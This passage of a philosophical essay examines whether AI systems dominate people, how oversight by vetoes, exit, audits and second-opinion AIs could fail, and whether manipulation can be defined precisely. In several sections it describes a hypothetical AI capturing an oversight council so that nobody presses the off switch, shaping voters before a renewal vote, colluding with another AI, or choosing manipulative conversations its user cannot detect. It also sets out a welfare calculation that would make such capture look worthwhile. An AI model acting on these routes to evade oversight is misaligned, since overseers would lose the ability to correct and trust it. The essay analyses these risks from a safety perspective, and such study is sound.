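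Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for domination, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow notes that the test works only if people have an accurate sense of their relationships. A charming superintelligence could put everyone at ease without giving up any power.

Critics object that republicans are only asking for security against interference. Suppose the AI has a one in a billion chance of ever interfering with Noor, while her elected government interferes every week with taxes and speed limits. It is hard to see why she is freer under the government. Pettit answers that giving people a better master is different from making him less of a master. If Noor could be certain of the odds, many people would think this difference mattered little. It matters more if her only evidence for the odds is the AI's good behaviour so far, because an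 AI that was waiting to interfere would behave the same way.

### Making power answerable

Republicans object only to arbitrary power. In one of Pettit's examples, a woman gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. He can interfere with her drinking, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. On one account, power is not arbitrary if rules that everyone knows reliably control it. On another, the people subject to it must control it themselves. On either account, an AI might avoid dominating people by consulting them, giving reasons for its decisions and letting them appeal.

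Sparrow thinks this would work for a government but not for a superintelligence. A government has to listen to reason partly because citizens can overthrow it if it doesn't. A superintelligence could consult people faithfully for a century, but if they could not overrule it, they would still depend on its willingness to listen.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that people can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. A patient might appeal against an AI's refusal to operate and find that no judge can follow the AI's reasoning. We already defer to central banks and other experts whose reasoning most of us can't follow, but legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and take their powers away. Rost worries that a superintelligence would reverse this relationship, since it would understand its supervisors much better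 than they understood it.

Judging an AI by its record would help with some decisions. A town can count how many patients die after operations an AI chose, without understanding why it chose them. Keeping a record of how well an AI influences people's values is much harder, because the people judging the results are the ones it influenced.

### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Sparrow argues that people would still be at the mercy of a superintelligence that never wanted to interfere with them, because it could interfere if it ever came to want to. They would be free only if its design made that desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that an AI limited in this way would still be a genuine agent. He also warns that an AI with fixed motives might hold on to an idea of people's interests that they no longer shared.

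Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the point about agency by arguing that most people cannot genuinely want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. That seems right. The warning about fixed motives is harder to answer, because the designers would have to decide permanently what counts as interference.

Making an AI unable to want to dominate people might also harm the AI. Bales argues that if an AI mattered morally for its own sake, creating it to want only to serve people would impair its autonomy, even if it were happy and free to leave. Such an AI would want to vacuum because a person wanted a clean room, and all its other desires would depend on someone else's in the same way. But an AI that can't want to dominate people needn't be a servant. It could lack that one desire and still have many interests of its own, just as most people do without any desire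 to torture children.

Giving people control over such an AI raises a similar problem. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that people who can shut down an AI at any time and for any reason have arbitrary power over it. If domination can wrong the AI, the republican argument also counts against the off switch.

### Trading independence for good results

Freedom is one good among others, and people might reasonably give some of it up. Luck imagines a future in which people grow decadent and decide to attack alien civilisations to protect their luxuries. They go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck prefers the AI that can stop them, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us when that is right. He compares this to parents, who have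 to dominate their children to some extent to care for them. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

Luck's example shows that it can be right to stop people from attacking others, which is also why we have police. The example gives much less support to an AI that overrules people's choices about their own lives. Bales describes a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. What he does can be wrong even if nobody ends up worse off. Sparrow accepts that some benefits might justify becoming an AI's pets, but he would still regard that prospect as a threat.

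In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about ceding decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people can, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational, just as people should drive less once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

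In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek on how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to an Axios report. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

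In these public statements, Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject handing society over to AI. Amodei's distinction is useful, but giving tasks to AI can turn into being governed by it if people lose the ability to take those tasks back. A town that lets an AI run its hospitals for thirty years may have no doctors left who could run them.

### Whether people would use their safeguards

*Digital Domination* (2025) describes Pettit's idea of "antipower", the power people have in return over those who govern them. The town's residents might have some antipower if they could refuse the AI's treatment, leave for another hospital, consult an independent AI or veto its decisions. But these safeguards protect the residents only if they are willing to use them, and a strong persuader could weaken that willingness.

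A right to refuse is weak if the AI runs the only hospital, because sick people will accept almost any terms. Patients also can't use this right until the AI offers a treatment, and by then it may have spent a year shaping what they want, which would also call their consent into question. The town could reduce this risk by barring the AI that proposes treatments from talking to patients beforehand.

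If residents can leave, they depend on the AI less, and the threat of leaving gives them influence over whoever runs it. That influence may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's participation. If AI can do the work instead, voting and consumer choice may give people less influence, even if no AI seizes power.

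An AI could also be such good company that nobody wanted to leave. To guard against this, the town could go without the AI for a month every two years, then let its contract lapse unless residents voted to renew it. The month would give residents a break from the AI's influence even if none of them wanted one. But an AI that foresaw the vote could spend the previous two years making sure residents would miss the AI when it was gone.

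A second, independent AI could warn residents that the first was manipulating them. The first AI might talk them out of asking for a second opinion, so the second should review its conversations automatically. How much this helps depends on how independent the two AIs are. If each misses one attempt at manipulation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the same company trained them in the same way, both might miss nearly one in ten. Two powerful AIs could also cooperate, which would leave the residents under the control of both.

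A veto seems stronger, because it lets people stop the AI even if it disagrees. Clark points out that the force of a veto depends both on whether people can use it and on how likely they are to do so. If a council of nine residents had a switch to shut down the AI, the AI could leave the switch alone and make sure that nobody on the council ever wanted to press it.

The council might also stop wanting to press the switch because the AI had behaved well for years. Clark calls this trust and contrasts it with capture, in which the AI degrades the council's information, options or ability to coordinate. We could tell them apart by asking whether the AI would be worse off if the council were certain to see its conduct accurately. If so, it has been gaining from controlling what the council sees. Clark concedes that this test fails when overseers can no longer evaluate what they see, because they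 can't then give informed trust.

Caring about people's welfare might not stop an AI from capturing the council. Clark cites the philosopher James Griffin, who counts unmanipulated preferences as part of well-being. Capture would then harm the council's members even if they never noticed and the hospitals improved. But if each of the nine members loses 100 units of well-being, and better hospitals give each of the town's 90,000 residents a tenth of a unit, the loss is 900 and the gain is 9,000. An AI that simply added up well-being would go ahead if it was sure of its goal and didn't expect the council to catch its mistakes.

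The sum changes if, as republicans believe, living under a power they can't contest is bad for all the residents. If each resident lost only a fifth of a unit, the total loss would be 18,000, twice the gain. An AI's designers could include this loss in its objective, or forbid capture whatever the benefits. Clark expects training to favour the kinds of welfare that developers can measure. This loss would be hard to measure, because residents whom the AI had talked out of objecting would not report it.

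## Whether a mind that predicts people well can use the idea of manipulation

Designers who forbid an AI to manipulate its overseers rely on it to recognize which of its options are manipulative. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that an AI might find that distinction less useful as it gets better at predicting people. If he is right, the search for a criterion for manipulation may have failed so far because there is nothing precise to describe.

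### Tracing an act to somebody's will

Byrnes says that we often treat our own reactions as features of things, so that a dirty nappy seems disgusting in itself. He thinks we do this with surprise too. Other people keep surprising us, so unpredictability comes to seem part of what a person is. Someone watching a woman reach for her coffee can't predict each movement of her hand, but can predict that she will drink it, and explains this by saying she wants the coffee. The wanting seems to begin with her and to have no cause of its own. We think of our own decisions in the same way.

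Learning what causes a decision makes it feel less like one's own. An empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, and a man who knows this may feel that his decision to have lunch is a little less his own. The more reliably the hormone predicted his decision, the less the decision would feel like his.

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. On Byrnes's account, we call this manipulation because we trace the act back past Ahmed's will to Bob's, and think of Ahmed as Bob's instrument. But Bob's decision had causes too, and we stop tracing at him only because we picture his will as having none.

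A mind that predicted people very well would have little use for this picture. It would see that Ahmed's decisions, and even his deepest wishes, result from his biology and circumstances and respond to interventions as predictably as anything else does. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where you can choose not to think about what will happen to the pile, but you can't let the rocks make up their own minds.

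The AI might still have the ordinary idea of manipulation without using it to plan. When people walk at night, the Moon seems to follow them. A NASA engineer can have this impression and still plan a flight to the Moon correctly, because the planning uses a different model. Byrnes fears that an AI would likewise plan its conversations with a detailed model of people, while its aversion to manipulation remained attached to a cruder one.

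He also thinks that "counsel" and "manipulation" often describe the same behaviour with different degrees of approval, much as people call themselves firm and others stubborn. People who learn to influence others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. The title of the famous self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, doesn't mention manipulation. An AI with the goal of filling the world with paperclips might gradually change people's norms to favour paperclips and classify this as helpful counsel.

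This is a good warning about how an AI might excuse itself, but it is weak evidence that no difference exists. People who start fights often claim self-defence, but some people who claim it really are defending themselves.

Byrnes concludes that manipulation probably has no "True Name", the alignment researcher John Wentworth's term for a precise definition that still captures what we care about when a powerful system optimises hard against it. He currently guesses that agency, corrigibility and responsibility have none either, or at least none that would help make AI safe.

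The second half of that guess matters, since Byrnes sets some definitions aside only because he has no way to make the humanlike AI he studies care about them. That doesn't show the definitions are incoherent. He also declines to comment on language models, which have learned how people use the word "manipulation" from an enormous amount of text.

He also considers the more hopeful possibility that a young AI would develop the same intuitions about free will as people, for the same reasons, and accomplish a great deal before it outgrew them. That might be enough to get humanity through the most dangerous period.

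### The wet sweater

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Wentworth gave a reason to expect a True Name, though he couldn't supply one. A general intelligence probably solves a big problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to a part that can solve any kind of problem. A part working on one problem could sometimes do better by taking over a part working on another. If this happened all the time, the system could never carry out a complicated plan. Any mind that plans well must therefore keep its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would all arrive at the same natural way to do this.

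Byrnes replied with the example of a man who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry his wool sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. On Wentworth's view, we need to explain why the part of the man's mind working on the drying doesn't just delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks the man's attention moves around the plan as eyes move around a large painting, and the goal of looking nice stays in the background the whole time. If he is right, the only lesson for AI would be to keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, which many people already regard as the obvious approach.

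Wentworth answered that deleting the goal of looking nice wouldn't help dry the sweater. The danger is that drying it takes attention away from looking nice. People do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes accepted that, but said they usually notice afterwards and learn from it.

Another commenter pointed out that people manage their own minds only in some ways. Someone might tie a string around a finger as a reminder to buy food, but wouldn't think of vomiting to become hungry enough to buy more. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, suggests part of an explanation. A baker going out for cocoa powder tries not to break her eggs on the way, because she needs them for the cake. So her goal of getting cocoa comes with limits that protect the rest of her plan. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* describes something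 similar. People's plans often leave gaps to fill later, as when someone decides to decorate a flat with paintings before knowing how to attach them to the wall.

All these limits depend on an already settled goal. Broken eggs count as interference because the baker wants a cake. When an AI talks to someone who is still working out what they want, no settled goal determines which changes count as interference. Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to Jacob Cannell, who thinks a powerful AI will learn to protect its own ability to act. An AI that wanted only paperclips would resist manipulation, but only because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. It would learn nothing from this about how to treat people who don't yet know what they want.

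The parts of a mind might also cooperate without any idea of manipulation. One commenter suggested that a part planning a trip to the shop can choose to turn left at the light, but has no option to brainwash the whole mind into caring only about the shop. That would work because somebody or some process had already removed the dangerous options. An AI talking to Ahmed would still have to decide which sentences to remove from its options.

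Another suggestion was that a mind could patch its weaknesses. If one part of the mind found a trick for overwriting other parts, the mind could change itself so that the trick no longer worked. Eventually only things like evidence, better explanations and open disagreement would still influence it, because a sensible mind wouldn't want to become immune to those. This is an attractive way to think about counsel, but people can't rewrite themselves whenever a superintelligence finds a weakness in them.

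### Definitions that let wills have causes

Perhaps we can keep the idea of manipulation without the idea of an uncaused will. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that the idea of wanting, for example, has a sound basis in control theory, the mathematics of systems that regulate themselves. A system controls something if it acts to bring that thing closer to a target state. A thermostat set to 20 degrees controls a room's temperature, even though something caused the setting.

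Byrnes agrees that such definitions exist but thinks the everyday idea is also partly incoherent. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended free will in a 1984 book and wrote in a new 2015 preface that it might have been better to abandon the term. The definition from control theory is also of little help in identifying manipulation. A thermostat that somebody turns up to 25 degrees controls the temperature just as well as before, so we would still have to say which changes to a person's targets are acceptable.

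Another commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. One party says false or partly true things that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. The definition fits Bob and Ahmed well. Byrnes replied that even if an example doesn't mention free will, a lifetime of thinking in those terms still colours how people understand it. That may be true of people, but it doesn't stop an AI from using the definition. Better prediction makes the concept easier to apply to lies, because an AI that could predict Ahmed perfectly would also know that he wouldn't have pressed the button if he had known what it did.

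The definition doesn't cover changes in what Ahmed wants. If Bob spends a year getting him to love pressing the button, Ahmed can press it without any false beliefs, and doing so will satisfy his own preferences as well as Bob's.

A third proposal avoids this by using evolutionary fitness as the standard, since persuasion can't change it. Persuasion counts as counsel if it benefits the listener, manipulation if it harms the listener and benefits the persuader, and stupidity if it harms both. But few people judge their lives by how many descendants they will have. If an AI tricked a couple into having a sixth child they didn't want, this standard might count that as counsel.

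Another reader described an idea from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The AI may take an action only if a person's possible future selves, including those who would have existed had the AI acted differently, like that action on the whole. Suppose an advertisement would make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. Most of the person's possible selves never see it. They can ask an honest AI what the advertisement would lead to, and they will hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show it.

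The same method can deal with gradual influence. Suppose an AI can give a woman a series of experiences that affect how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The first moves her by 1/2 in either direction, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. The AI could move her almost a full unit towards cats by choosing only experiences that favour them. But if every possible series counts equally, her possible future selves are spread evenly between one unit towards cats and one unit towards dogs, and their average is where she started. The AI can't gain much by choosing the order of the experiences.

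The answer is less clear if a single experience would move her a full unit towards cats and nothing would move her towards dogs. If the selves who have the experience and those who don't count equally, the shift is half a unit, but other weights would change that. The reader who described the idea expected it to give terrible results for extremely capable AIs if it relied only on future humans, but thought it might work if people could pass the decision to an AI they already had good reason to trust.

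### Agency from a limited point of view

Byrnes's argument assumes that an idea has a problem if it depends on how well an observer can predict. Abram Demski's account of "Vingean agency" (2022), which builds on work by Yudkowsky, makes that dependence part of the definition of an agent. On this account, something is an agent to an observer who can predict its results more easily than its actions. For example, a novice watching a chess grandmaster play a weak opponent can predict who will win but not the next move.

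Temperature has a similar role in physics. An observer who could track every particle in a gas wouldn't need temperature to predict what the gas would do, but could still calculate the temperature. Agency may likewise be a legitimate concept for observers with limited foresight, as Byrnes acknowledges. A superintelligence that could predict the grandmaster's every move could still work out that the human spectators can't, and it could follow a rule stated from their point of view.

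But Byrnes shows that even a rigorous version of Demski's definition wouldn't identify manipulation. If an AI brainwashed him into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he came up with a clever plan to make them, onlookers could predict that he would make paperclips but not how, so he would still be an agent in Demski's sense. The definition depends on how someone pursues a goal, and the brainwashing happened before he started pursuing this one.

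A commenter defending the approach tried to extend it to changes in the person. The extension uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which describes trust in one's own future opinions:

P(X | my later probability for X is p) = p

A person who knows what probability she will later assign to a claim should usually assign it now. If a juror knew that she would think a defendant 80 percent likely to be guilty after hearing all the evidence, she should think so already. But she shouldn't adopt the opinions she expects to have when drunk, or after somebody has deceived her about her own memories. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person would now defer to the opinions it leads to, and illegitimate otherwise. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their desires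 as legitimate.

This test handles Byrnes's example, since hardly anyone would now defer to a future self who lived for paperclips. The commenter admits that it leaves open what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes finds "legitimate" more helpful than "not manipulative", but doesn't consider it a True Name. The test also has the same timing problem as consent, because what someone would defer to now may already reflect the AI's influence.

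### Pink ponies

If no definition of manipulation is exact enough, people could judge individual cases themselves. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks the problem has no perfect solution but probably has a satisfactory one. In that solution, the user tells the AI not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulation, and to ask her about doubtful cases.

Another reader objected by imagining an AI that also wants a future full of pink ponies. The AI would look for the conversation that would lead to the most ponies without the user considering it manipulation. The user might never object during the conversation, but if someone described the arrangement to her beforehand, she would expect it to end in severe manipulation.

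For example, suppose the AI can choose among 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative, and the user would recognise 99 percent of those. She would accept the 9,000 honest conversations and the ten manipulative ones she didn't recognise. If the AI chose at random among these, it would manipulate her about once in 900 times. If it chose the one that led to the most ponies, it might manipulate her every time, since the ten she can't recognise may well be the most effective.

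The first commenter replied that if an honest AI could persuade the user to want ponies, she probably liked ponies a lot. The commenter added that the AI would have to tell her it kept emphasising how wonderful ponies were, and she could tell it to stop. The first argument has the same weakness as any test that relies on a person's approval after she has been influenced, but the chance to object during the conversation does protect her.

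The objector said he would turn such an AI off. The AI would therefore benefit from making sure that nobody asked the question that revealed its plans, or that somebody more tolerant asked it. It could also commit in advance to behaviour that would sound less alarming when described honestly.

The defender thinks this misdescribes the AI. An AI that really wanted to avoid what the user considers manipulation would use all its intelligence to notice it, and would have to fool itself to get around her standard. This is a good answer if the AI cares more about her standard than about ponies. The defender concedes that an AI with strong aims of its own, plus a rule against manipulation, might not be safe. The objector doubts that training will produce an AI that cares most about the user's standard, and expects it to produce one that wants something like positive feedback from people, which would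 take the place of the ponies.

### How exact the idea has to be

People use many concepts successfully without an exact definition. *Concepts Don't Work That Way* gives the example of knowledge, which philosophers tried to define as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and others followed. In one, a driver passes through a region with three fake barn fronts for every real barn, happens to look at a real one, and thinks it is a barn. This belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. People went on distinguishing knowledge from lucky guesses anyway. Similarly, counterexamples to every definition of manipulation needn't stop people from recognising clear cases.

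A concept can also depend on people's reactions and still guide a mind that predicts those reactions. For example, whether a remark is insulting depends largely on how people understand it. An AI that knew exactly what would offend each person could avoid insulting people more reliably than anyone else could.

A false assumption is a more serious problem for an idea than vagueness, but the idea can sometimes survive it. "Witch" stopped being a useful description of people once we stopped believing in magic, but we still talk about sunrise although we know that the Earth turns. Byrnes wonders why he should want an AI to avoid manipulation if the idea is confused. The idea seems to survive in the case of lies, since we can describe what Bob did to Ahmed without assuming an uncaused will and still object to it. It is less clear what remains of the idea when an AI changes someone's values honestly,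 and philosophers who accept that decisions have causes disagree about such cases.

Vagueness does more harm when somebody is looking for ways to exploit it. Most taxpayers can follow a rule against artificial schemes without knowing exactly which schemes it covers, but a skilled adviser can look for one that falls just outside it. Courts can respond by asking what the law was for, which works partly because judges can usually understand what the adviser did. People judging a superintelligence might not understand what it had done.

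How much vagueness we can tolerate therefore depends on what else the AI wants. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that designers could aim for AI that follows instructions safely, rather than AI with long-term goals that would have to remain acceptable under extreme optimisation. This would leave more room for error in the AI's motives. An AI without a strong wish for ponies has no reason to search for the ten conversations its user can't recognise.

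Byrnes doubts that designers can avoid giving AI strong aims. He thinks that people who solve difficult new problems usually care directly about the result, and he suspects that an AI that could do this would have to care too, though he holds this opinion lightly. Its designers would then be relying on a vague rule to restrain a system with a strong incentive to find exceptions to it.
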